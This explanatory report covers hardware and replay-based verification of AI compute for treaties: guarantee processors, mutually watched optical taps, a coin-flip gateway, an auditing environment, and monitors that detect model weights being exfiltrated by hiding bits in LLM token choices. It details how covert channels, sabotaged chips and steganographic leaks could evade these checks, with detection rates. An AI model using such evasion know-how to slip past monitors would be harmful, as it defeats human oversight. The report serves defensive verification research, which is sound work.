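*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, checks the work against agreed rules and signs a certificate with a secret key. If somebody opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the key and can destroy the accelerator. The design would be public, so any state could examine it. Petrie and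 colleagues argue that the device could act as the neutral third party that rival states are unlikely to find among existing institutions.

The guarantee processor provides more detailed evidence than a tap at the boundary because it can observe what each accelerator computes and where its data comes from. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a group of these processors could count the operations that went into a large model. Each processor logs the operations of its own accelerator. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the processor attaches its log. The receiving processor adds any entries it doesn't have yet, and where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

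The log needs a separate entry for each accelerator because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs another 1,000 and sends back its result with a running total of 3,000. The first would add that total to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two performed only 3,000 operations.

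A log for a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes. The processors can use it to certify that a model stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the exact number of operations. Data from outside the cluster needs an explanation too, because a developer could otherwise split a long training run into short ones and present each unfinished model as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect such data or that the system delay it. If each run stopped at 10²⁶ operations and its results had to wait three months before re-entering the cluster, reaching 10²⁷ would take more than two years.

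Checks on the chip would also make the verifier less dependent on watching every cable. The guarantee processors encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and give the keys only to approved recipients, so another machine connected by a hidden cable could not read the data it received. The same encryption could limit how many accelerators an operator can connect, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. A guarantee processor could also block a forbidden job.

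Trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas in some processors, are the closest existing product. They can sign a statement about the software they have loaded, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using them in 2025 to document how developers train models. But Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server and that the company did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers also sometimes break these environments without touching the hardware. Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted access to the machines.

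### Why a chip is hard to certify

Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. Before relying on such a chip, a state would have to know that nobody sabotaged it during design or manufacture. He cites researchers who changed the doping of a chip's transistors (the small amounts of impurities that determine how they conduct). The change added no components and left the layout unchanged, so it would be nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

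*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), which Cankaya and colleagues also cite, surveys methods for checking chips and concludes that none is sufficient by itself against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could tamper with a block of circuitry the designer licensed from another company, or replace the silicon inside a finished package. No software update can repair such a chip once it is in use.

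Even a tap that only computes hashes needs an optical receiver with a complex signal processor to turn varying amounts of light into bits. According to Cankaya, securing the supply chain of such a processor takes years and expensive facilities, even if only one government has to trust the result.

The same two-sided problem has arisen in nuclear arms control. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it could also reveal the design. Researchers therefore developed information barriers, devices that analyse the measurements in isolation and show the inspector only a non-sensitive result. One, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and reports only pass or fail. Another, TRIS, uses custom circuits to perform a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

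Cankaya concludes from this history that the only jointly trusted electronics to come out of three decades of work were extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". A jointly trusted AI monitor may still be possible, but a guarantee processor would have to do far more than an information barrier. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

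### How proponents of on-chip checks respond

Petrie and Aarne wrote before Cankaya made these objections, but they had already considered sabotage and suggested three defences:

- Experts from all sides could study the published design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and colleagues would also take some of the chips apart.
- The guarantee processor could be an FPGA, whose uniform structure is easier to check. Its owner could also choose among several circuits that do the same job, which would make sabotage at the factory harder.
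- Several manufacturers could each supply a guarantee processor for the same accelerator. All of them would run the same check, and with three processors, a majority could decide.

Scans would be of little use against altered doping. Using chips from several manufacturers is a better defence because it works even if one of the chips is bad, although Petrie and Aarne warn that somebody could use each additional processor to sabotage the accelerator. This defence also no longer relies on a single trusted chip and is close to Cankaya's own solution.

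They also argue, much as in the covert adversary model, that even an imperfect system could deter cheating with help from inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A prover that wanted to run a large forbidden job would have to tamper with thousands of accelerators, and random inspections would probably find some of them.

But Petrie and Aarne concede that a state that helps to design the system could plant a subtle weakness, for example by proposing an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. They think it may be very hard to guard against this with confidence. They also think that states can probably break the best existing enclosures, though outsiders don't know the cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against tampering by states as an open challenge.

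The best existing enclosures were not designed for AI chips. In April 2025, only four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the standard for tamper-resistant encryption hardware. An enclosure for AI chips also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each Nvidia B200.

Time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with the system built in would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster. They consider a modified network card the most promising place for the guarantee processor, and think a protective enclosure based on seals, locks and cameras could be ready in one to three years.

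An enclosure can surround a chip, a server, a rack or, in the most extreme example, an entire data centre. An enclosure around a data centre is nearly the same thing as a monitored perimeter, so the two camps disagree mainly about the electronics inside it and whether rival states could ever rely on the same electronics.

### Letting each side watch the other's device

Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls the alternative "watching the watchers". Each party relies only on its own processors, and the fibres between the two sets of processors let each party see what the other's receive and send. The parties then need to agree only on simple optical components. The basic one is the passive splitter, which in its simplest form is two fused strands of glass with no transistors or software, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

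Consider a hash on its way from the tap to the verifier. The verifier relies on the tap, and the prover suspects it.

1. The tap computes the hash and sends it out as pulses of light. A splitter in the fibre gives the prover an identical copy.
2. The prover compares the copy with its own hash. Any given data has only one correct hash, so the tap can't choose what to send, and the comparison exposes even a single wrong bit.
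3. The tap could still hide a message in the exact moment of each pulse, or in properties of the light that the prover's receiver does not measure. The outgoing signal therefore passes through a relay that the prover runs. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and then emits fresh light on its own schedule, which removes both kinds of hidden message.
4. The verifier now has to worry that the relay changes the hashes. A second splitter, behind the relay, sends a copy back to the verifier's tap, which compares it with what it originally sent.

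If the relay holds each batch of hashes until the prover has finished comparing them, it can stop a leak before anything leaves the building. The prover could also try to remove hashes before they reach the verifier. Cankaya suggests the taps could regularly sign a short summary of all the hashes so far, which would reveal any gap.

Some of these links must carry data in only one direction. An optical isolator can serve as a data diode because it lets light through only one way. For extra safety, the sending device can be built without a receiver and the receiving device without a laser. The prover can also place splitters on both sides of the isolator to look for light travelling the wrong way. The one-way restriction matters most where the verifier's challenges enter the auditing environment, since that link could otherwise carry secrets back to the verifier.

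Under this arrangement, compromising a single device is not enough for either side to cheat. A prover that corrupted the verifier's tap would have to keep it producing plausible hashes, because the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped. A verifier that hid a spying function in its own tap would still have to get the stolen data past the prover's copy and the relay.

### Inside the Secure Gateway Device

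Cankaya and colleagues apply the same principle to the active warden in their Secure Gateway Device. The device needs a warden because hashes alone don't stop the prover from hiding data in packet headers. For example, when a computer in the data centre opens a connection to the outside, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers for its own end, and that choice can carry almost 15 bits of hidden data.

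Some header fields are easy to clean. For example, the warden can set padding to zeros because nothing depends on its content. Other fields have to be unpredictable. TCP, a standard protocol for internet connections, numbers the data in each connection from a random starting value. An outsider who could predict this value could insert forged data or take over the connection. Using a fixed value or a public formula would prevent hidden messages but make the prover's service easier to attack. A random value avoids that danger, but a party that picked it alone could use it to hide messages.

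The gateway solves this with a coin-flip protocol, in which the two parties produce random numbers together. It processes a packet in five stages.

1. Draw the numbers. Before the packet arrives, a device belonging to each party chooses a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both have committed themselves, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The result is random if at least one party chose at random.
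2. Rewrite the header. The warden takes the next number from the prepared list and writes it into the field.
3. Re-time. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. In Cankaya's example, the delay is 10 milliseconds.
4. Hash. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents of each group of packets. The hash does not cover the rewritten headers, so this stage can also come before the rewriting.
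5. Report. The hashes go to the verifier through the prover's relay.

Both parties observe the warden through splitters and check that it uses the right number each time, so neither has to trust its manufacturer. Drawing the numbers in advance keeps packets from waiting for a coin flip.

In this protocol, the party that reveals its number second learns the result first and could refuse to continue if it doesn't like it. Such refusals would be easy to notice, so a covert adversary couldn't use them often. Both devices know the upcoming numbers because they need them to check the warden. If the verifier's device could pass these numbers on, the verifier could attack the prover's connections, so this device must have no unwatched way to communicate.

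The splitters also let the parties detect a wrong header value, but not recall the packet that contains it, so the gateway needs a reliable alarm. One open question Cankaya lists is what kind of alarm channel would be secure enough if the two parties' processors disagreed and one party was a hostile state.

A prover that chooses its own keys for encryption inside the data centre could also hide messages in those keys. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the parties could generate the keys by coin flip too.

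### The auditing environment

The auditing environment is harder to protect than the taps because it needs programmable computers that work on the prover's secrets. These computers have to reassemble files, run large models and judge what the models were used for. Cankaya accepts that this gives attackers more opportunities, but the environment may fit into three server racks, which the parties can guard much more strictly than an entire data centre.

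He proposes at least three small clusters, one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each has its own trusted computing base, the hardware and software that its owner has to rely on. The clusters come from different supply chains and share as little software as possible, because a flaw common to all of them would make the check unreliable. Each cluster is separately air-gapped.

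When the verifier challenges a hash, splitters deliver the same inputs to all three clusters. Each cluster separately checks the record and replays the computation. The environment releases a verdict only if all three agree, and the verdict then passes through the same kind of relay as the hashes. By default the verdict has a short, fixed format that leaves almost no room for a hidden message. If everything is in order, for example, it may contain just the challenged hashes.

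Unanimity protects the prover's secrets better than the majority vote that Petrie and Aarne suggest for guarantee processors, because two colluding clusters can't release anything by themselves. But it also lets any one party block a verdict. A prover that expects to fail a check could make its cluster disagree and blame a fault. In Cankaya's design, a disagreement triggers an investigation, so the prover can't simply escape the check this way, but how the investigation would work is still undecided.

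The verifier could exploit faults as well. If its cluster deliberately returns a wrong result, no verdict appears, and from that the verifier can learn one bit about the prover's data, the answer to a yes-or-no question. A leak of a few bits from the prover's servers hardly matters, because a model's weights are enormous, but Cankaya warns that even fewer than ten bits could be harmful in the auditing environment. He wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they become suspicious.

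Replaying a large model requires fast accelerators, and both parties may have only ones that someone else made. Nvidia designed most of the accelerators in use in 2025, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them. Cankaya therefore divides each party's cluster into a small, secure computer, the instructor, and a fast machine that nobody has to trust, the executor. The instructor gives the executor the inputs of a computation but not the output that the prover claims. The executor returns its result, and the instructor compares it with the claimed output. A sabotaged executor can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed output.

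Instead of withholding the text of the answer, the instructor can reveal all of it and ask for the activations that the model computes while processing it. These are much harder to guess than the text.

This protection fails if the executor can learn the claimed output another way. The prover supplies the prompt and technical settings, and could hide the expected result in them for an accelerator it had sabotaged. The verifier could reduce this risk by choosing an executor from a different manufacturer. Cankaya also combines an untrusted copy of the prover's machine with a slower or different machine under the verifier's control. This second machine can at least confirm that the result is approximately right.

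Engineers have built systems on similar principles. TrustGuard places a small "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and lets an output through only if the results match. An FPGA prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware description code, which suggests that the part that controls the output can be small enough to check thoroughly. But TrustGuard relies on one sentry that everybody trusts. SAFER PATH uses a small controller to distribute work across processors that may have been sabotaged. Its defence depends on using different kinds of processors, but the prototype had 30 identical cores on a single FPGA, so it did not test that defence.

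Aircraft, railways and spacecraft also use several computers that check each other, mainly to catch accidental faults. These systems don't have to keep one computer's owner from spying on another's data, but the auditing environment does. It also requires different machines to produce identical results, which depends on whether exact replay is possible. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical, they could replace the environment.

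### What the parties still have to guard

When each side monitors the other's devices, both still need trust, but they mostly have to trust components and places that people can inspect, rather than chips.

| Component | Who has to trust it | How the parties check or protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor in the tap | Verifier | The prover recomputes every hash |
| Relay for hashes and verdicts | Prover | The verifier's device compares what it sent with what came out |
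| Active warden | Neither | Both parties' devices check the rewritten fields |
| Executors in the auditing environment | Neither | Instructors withhold the claimed output |
| Instructors | Each party trusts its own | The clusters compare their results |
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Joint inspection, including laboratory tests |
| Cables, enclosures and buildings | Both | Guards, cameras, sensors and inspections |

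The arrangement depends heavily on the last two rows. An extra fibre that bypasses the tap would defeat it, even if the processors checked each other carefully. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to remove any splitter at short notice and take it to a laboratory, so technicians must be able to replace these parts without shutting down the link. The verifier could also use its radio and sound sensors for spying, so the sensors may send only an alarm, and both parties test them.

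A verifier could also bribe or recruit the inspectors, so the prover may insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other. Protection must also begin before the system is running, because an attacker could replace a component during delivery, construction or repair. Cankaya leaves the procedure for secure installation to later work.

Requiring each party to make its own processors is more demanding than it appears from the table. This is hard to reconcile with Cankaya's wish for a system that the parties can install within weeks or months using parts already on the market. His argument about optical receivers applies here too. If securing a signal processor's supply chain takes years for one government, the parties can meet his timetable only if they already have suitable domestic parts. His design doesn't need a jointly trusted chip, which may be impossible to make,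 but each side still needs chips that it can trust by itself.

Protection against signal leakage from the building also needs development. Governments already have standards for rooms that hold secret information, but these standards aim to prevent almost any leakage and don't suit rapid, large-scale construction. For example, high-grade filters that stop signals on power lines are made in small numbers, and workers assemble and test most of them by hand.

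Several connections in the design are still missing. Cankaya asks how to power the taps and the auditing environment securely, and how data and software should enter the environment, since some device has to create the light signal before a splitter can copy it. He also hasn't settled whether the verifier's equipment would be inside the prover's facility or near it. In either case, somebody would have to protect the link that carries hashes, challenges and verdicts.

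Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. It could show whether the warden, the coin flips and the hashing work together at realistic speeds. To test the guards, the enclosures and the supply chains, specialists would have to try to break into a complete installation, which nobody has built yet.

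## How much information can leave unexplained

A hidden message can get out even if every device in the perimeter works correctly, because the message may be inside the data the devices record. A tap hashes an answer without interpreting it, and an active warden cleans a packet's headers but not its contents. The verifier therefore needs to know how much of the outgoing data the declared work explains.

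Under the rule in Cankaya's note on taps, outgoing data must follow from the recorded inputs and the declared state of the machines, such as the models' weights, the software and its settings. An output that an auditor can derive from these alone can't also carry the result of some other computation. Cankaya calls whatever an auditor can't derive a free variable. The maximum rate at which hidden data can leave is the number of free bits in each event multiplied by how often the event occurs.

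### A yardstick for leaks

To judge whether a leak matters, Cankaya imagines a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 10⁸ tokens per second. A prover that wanted to carry out 0.1 per cent of this output in secret would have to move 100,000 tokens per second. Without any wrapping, a token takes up 16 to 32 bits:

100,000 × 16 bits = 1.6 megabits per second

100,000 × 32 bits = 3.2 megabits per second.

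For 0.01 per cent of the output, the requirement falls to between 160 and 320 kilobits per second. Cankaya admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Dividing 1.6 megabits by 10⁸ tokens gives 0.016 bits per token, or one hidden bit in about 60 tokens of ordinary output. Expressed per token, the yardstick applies to a cluster of any size and is easier to compare with experiments on single models. However, it may make the verifier's position look stronger than it is, because text compresses well. If compression reduced a token to less than one bit, as Scher and Thiergart expect, the same 100,000 tokens would need less than 100 kilobits per second.

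Cankaya guesses that strict rules and good replay could limit hidden data to about 100 bits per second in total. That is roughly six 16-bit tokens per second from a cluster that produces 100 million, and 1/16,000 of the lower end of the yardstick. But he calls his numbers "informed guesses at best", since he had no measurements of real traffic. He considers this rate the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough on their own.

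The guess also assumes that replay is almost perfect, because at 10⁸ tokens per second, 100 bits per second is only one unexplained bit per million tokens.

### Why replayed answers can differ

GPUs round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a GPU keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

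Such differences rarely matter to customers. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, sent 1,000 times to a large Qwen model that always chose the most likely token, produced 80 different answers. A verifier who tolerates such differences to accommodate honest operators also allows a dishonest operator to hide data in them.

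Cankaya (2026) traces nearly all of this variation to causes a prover can record in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Servers process several requests together in a batch. The batch size changes the shape of the calculation, which determines the routine the software uses and so the order of the additions. The same batch size therefore gives the same result. The only unpredictable cause Cankaya found is atomic addition, in which different parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

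He ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented Nvidia GPUs with two common, unmodified inference programs. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs usually matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards, as long as he kept the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs the same. The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to integers, because the routine that unpacked them used atomic addition. For one of these models, a different unpacking routine removed the variation.

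*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search. Repeated runs were identical, but the results changed with the batch size and between two common families of processors. With one compressed number format, they also shifted by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch, whereas in Cankaya's tests only the number of other requests mattered. For a compressed format like this, a prover would have to record whole batches, not just their size.

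### Replaying an answer exactly

Cankaya lists what the prover has to record so that an auditor can reproduce the model's calculations bit for bit:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the operator divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of all software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each forward pass

Most of these stay the same for long periods, and the batch size adds one whole number per forward pass. If a server reads prompts and writes answers in the same pass, it also has to record each request's stage and length. To reproduce the text as well, the auditor needs the settings for choosing tokens, including the seed from which the software generates random numbers.

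The auditor doesn't need the prover's type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every GPU rounding step on an ordinary processor and tested it on Qwen3 4B, a small language model. Its results for one of the two main parts of the model's layers exactly matched those of four types of Nvidia GPU. For the other, more complicated part, all 71 million intermediate values matched at a length of 4,000 tokens. He also checked a full pass through all 36 layers. This could suit audits where neither party trusts the available accelerators, because each could replay samples on processors from its own supply chain.

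The computing required looks manageable. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 average requests a day would take about three high-end server processors at ordinary efficiency. He expects imitating the rounding steps to require at least ten times as many.

The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no type of calculation that his program lacks, and several such models gave identical results in repeated runs on GPUs. The program also doesn't imitate the proprietary routines that Nvidia's library sometimes uses on Hopper GPUs for texts shorter than 250 tokens. Cankaya didn't test training, in which some of the standard routines use atomic addition. He ran his experiments on rented machines, so the record-keeping still needs a trial in a large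 commercial service, where batches change constantly.

An operator could instead use routines that add numbers in the same order for any batch size. Cankaya cites one set that reduced output by about 20 per cent, while DeepSeek reports very little loss with the routines for its V4 model. But the verifier could then no longer infer the batch size from the results, which might otherwise help it detect an undeclared request among the declared ones.

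### Allowing for small differences

If exact replay is impossible, for example because the auditor has different GPUs from the prover and no program to emulate the prover's GPUs, the verifier has to decide which mismatches have innocent causes. Karvonen and colleagues developed a test for this called Token-DiFR. Text generation is usually partly random, so two honest runs differ unless they use the same random numbers. The prover therefore declares the seed that generates its random numbers, and the auditor uses the same seed.

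For each possible token, the software adds a random number to the model's own score and selects the token with the highest total. The auditor recomputes these totals and subtracts the total of the prover's token from that of the winner:

difference = total of the auditor's token − total of the prover's token.

The difference is zero when both chose the same token and small when there was nearly a tie. Rounding is unlikely to explain a large difference. The auditor can check a whole answer in one pass, often three to five times faster than the model can generate it.

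In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. With just 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished an honest server from one that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. The test was less sensitive when the auditor had to allow for two types of GPU, needing up to a few thousand tokens to detect most violations. It also had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness of one model's choices in that case.

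A second version compares short fingerprints of the model's activations and needs only two tokens to detect the same compression. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that such fingerprints prove only that the model processed a text, not that the model wrote it. The fingerprints can't rule out a message hidden in the choice of words, so the verifier still needs the test on tokens.

Compressing a model affects all its answers, but someone hiding data can limit their deviations to places where honest servers sometimes deviate too. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues studied this problem in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Their attacker has taken over a server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights in its answers. They tested their method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and concluded that it could provide strong protection at minimal extra cost.

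The protection is weaker by the standards of a treaty. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the method leaves less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum of 17 bits per token for one of the models:

0.005 × 17 bits ≈ 0.1 bits per token.

This is about 200 times less than without verification but still three to six times the yardstick's limit. At a site where 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes the site runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer. Even so, Cankaya and colleagues think hidden data in answers exceeds everything else that could pass their gateway by orders of magnitude.

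### Adding up weak evidence

Evidence against a patient cheater accumulates over many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured how often an honest server's output differs from a replay. Across four models, 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, and 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm triggered by every mismatch would go off almost constantly.

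Their method looks at how close the tie was, since honest mismatches are rare when one token wins clearly. It works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch wider than a set threshold and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often *A* is 1 on an honest server, and *λ* is the size of the bet. The evidence rises when *A* is 1 and falls when it is 0. The monitor runs this calculation for seven thresholds, averages the results and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If future traffic resembles the honest sample used to set *q*, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long monitoring continues.

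An attacker who didn't know the seed was easy to catch. The monitor raised the alarm in every simulated series of answers, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. In a treaty, however, the prover runs the server and knows the seed. The results for an attacker with that knowledge are mixed:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Equivalent at 10⁸ tokens per second | Series detected within 250 answers |
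|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 1.0 Mbit/s | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 2.6 Mbit/s | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0165 | 1.7 Mbit/s | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 3.0 Mbit/s | 0% |

The rates in the third column are calculated, since nobody ran these attacks on a whole cluster. They are close to the yardstick, so a verifier's ability to detect a leak of that size may depend on the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the mismatches it produces under honest operation can hide more data. Checking more than 250 answers would help only if the hidden data pushed the mismatch rate above what the monitor accepts as honest.

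A treaty also makes the honest sample harder to obtain. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume that the owner of the weights can calibrate the monitor on trusted traffic and do so again whenever the serving system changes. If the prover supplied the sample, it would have a reason to make honest operation look as noisy as possible.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest a different remedy for answers that an auditor can't replay exactly. The server could send about 50 likely tokens to the active warden, which would add just enough random noise to outweigh the rounding differences and then choose one. They estimate that this would add only microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds, but nobody has tested it.

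### Counting the unexplained bits

Replay can produce a measurement instead of a pass or fail. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, would measure how well permitted work predicts what leaves the perimeter. As in Cankaya's procedure, the verifier challenges random samples of the committed traffic. The prover must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts the sampled output well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry the results of undeclared work.

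Information theory provides a way to express this in bits. If a computation gives the recorded token a probability of *p*, the token contains log₂(1/*p*) bits that the computation doesn't explain. A token predicted with certainty contains none, and one with a probability of one half contains one bit. As an illustration, suppose a replay predicts the recorded token correctly 99 per cent of the time and there is only one alternative. The average is then

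0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits per token.

At a match rate of 99.9 per cent, the average falls to about 0.011 bits, just below the yardstick of 0.016 bits. None of the four models that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested matched its replay that often. A verifier can improve on this simple count by accounting for where near ties occur, because the other tokens are almost certain.

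Measuring unexplained outgoing information in bits per second lets the parties negotiate a limit instead of arguing over each mismatch. It also gives a prover a reason to make its system more reproducible. A verifier still can't tell whether the unexplained bits contain a message, and a prover that stays within the limit can use all of them to send one.

The proposal describes three ways to run the computation without revealing the prover's secrets. The prover could run it in an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could run it in an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof. Zero-knowledge proofs remain slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 800 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, although Liang and colleagues' method is faster. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no measurements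 from one.

### Rules for administrative traffic

Replay can't reproduce some administrative data, such as temperatures, fan speeds and precise times, so the parties need rules to limit it. They can round values to reduce the free bits in each message, or summarise them to reduce the number of messages. As an illustration, suppose each of 100,000 GPUs reported its temperature every second, and five bits of each reading were unpredictable. The reports would leave room for 500 kilobits of hidden data per second, almost a third of the lower yardstick. If the operator instead reported one average per minute for each unit of 256 GPUs, with the same five free bits, the total would fall to about 33 bits per second.

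Fixed formats remove other choices. Two messages can have the same meaning but differ in their spacing or the order of their entries. Digital signatures require one agreed way of writing each message, and standards for this exist for the data formats XML and JSON. The parties could adopt such a standard and agree on the order in which servers send messages. Cankaya's note compares this to the filters companies use to keep confidential data from leaving their networks.

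Once these rules exist, an auditor can easily check them, because the tap has already hashed the reports. The auditor opens a sample and sees whether it contains more unpredictable data than the parties allow. Deciding what to allow is harder, because engineers use detailed diagnostics to find faults. Some other variation may be avoidable. Cankaya's system overview mentions unpublished work in which special networking software produced identical packets on every run.

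The guess of 100 bits per second may also assume too few messages. It assumes 10,000 requests per second, which at 10⁸ tokens per second means an average answer of 10,000 tokens. A usage study that Cankaya cites elsewhere found an average of about 600 tokens in late 2025. With answers of that length, the cluster would handle about 167,000 requests per second, and the total of any free data attached to requests would be about 17 times larger.

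Replay cannot explain gaps caused by real faults, such as answers that break off when a GPU fails. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about one kilobit per day could leave through these gaps for 200,000 GPUs, based on failure rates from one of Meta's training runs. A prover could fake more failures, so they suggest checking the records for suspicious failure rates.

### Signals outside the monitored links

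Explaining all the recorded traffic achieves little if data can leave by another route (a side channel), such as radio, sound or electrical signals in cables and pipes. In his note on taps, Cankaya considers the risk negligible if the parties take basic precautions, because published attacks on ordinary computers usually transmit very slowly. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) starts from a harder case, in which a state hides purpose-built transmitters inside its servers. Without defences, some side channels could then carry megabits per second, as much as the yardstick.

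MIRI doesn't aim to stop every bit. It would tolerate a few kilobits per second, which makes the defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, sending out a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take more than three years. The survey combines four types of defence with guards and cameras:

- Inspectors look for equipment that has no legitimate purpose and take some of it apart.
- Enclosures and filters weaken any signal on its way out.
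- Jammers add noise that the prover can't predict.
- Sensors listen for signals that shouldn't be there, which forces a cheater to transmit faintly.

The last three exploit the same law of physics. The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits the data rate *C* of a channel by its range of frequencies *B* and the ratio of signal *S* to noise *N*:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

The noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal to limit a frequency range of one gigahertz to one kilobit per second. This ratio seems attainable, since tests suggest that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies.

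MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's cost. But the survey is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the complete set of defences against a determined attacker. Its author asks readers to look for routes missing from the list and is unsure whether even destructive inspections would find well-hidden equipment.

The limit may also be looser for a large site than it appears. MIRI's example puts an enclosure around each group of eight racks. With 72 GPUs per rack, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 174 enclosures. If each leaked 5 kilobits per second and the building's outer boundary stopped none of it, the total would be about 870 kilobits per second, more than half of the lower yardstick.

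### What a few bits are worth

All these limits restrict the volume of data that can leave, not its value. Large files become impractical long before short messages do:

| Rate | Where it comes from | 16-bit tokens per second | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Mbit/s | Estimate by Cankaya and colleagues for inexact replay at 200,000 GPUs | 2.5 million | 2.3 days |
| 1.6 Mbit/s | Cankaya's yardstick for 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 58 days |
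| 5 kbit/s | MIRI's example for physical defences | About 310 | 51 years |
| 100 bit/s | Cankaya's guess with strict rules and good replay | About 6 | 2,500 years |

A rate of 100 bits per second is too slow to steal a frontier model or run a secret chatbot for many users, but it carries about 540,000 tokens a day, enough for several books. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds, and the answer to a yes-or-no question needs only one bit. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the leaks their monitor misses may be too slow for bulk theft of weights but could still carry small secrets.

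Cankaya and colleagues reply that almost any meaningful output is too large for such a narrow route. The main remaining risk they identify is a long secret computation whose result fits into a short message. For example, a prover might use thousands of GPUs for a month to find the best of several designs for a new model, then send out only that design's number. A limit on outgoing data can't prevent this, so the verifier also has to limit undeclared computing inside the perimeter.

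## How much undeclared work fits inside one perimeter

Taps at a perimeter record what enters and leaves, but they don't limit what the machines inside compute. In the worst case, a prover could use every accelerator inside for secret work, so the possible damage depends on how many accelerators there are and how fast they run.

### Training time by size of perimeter

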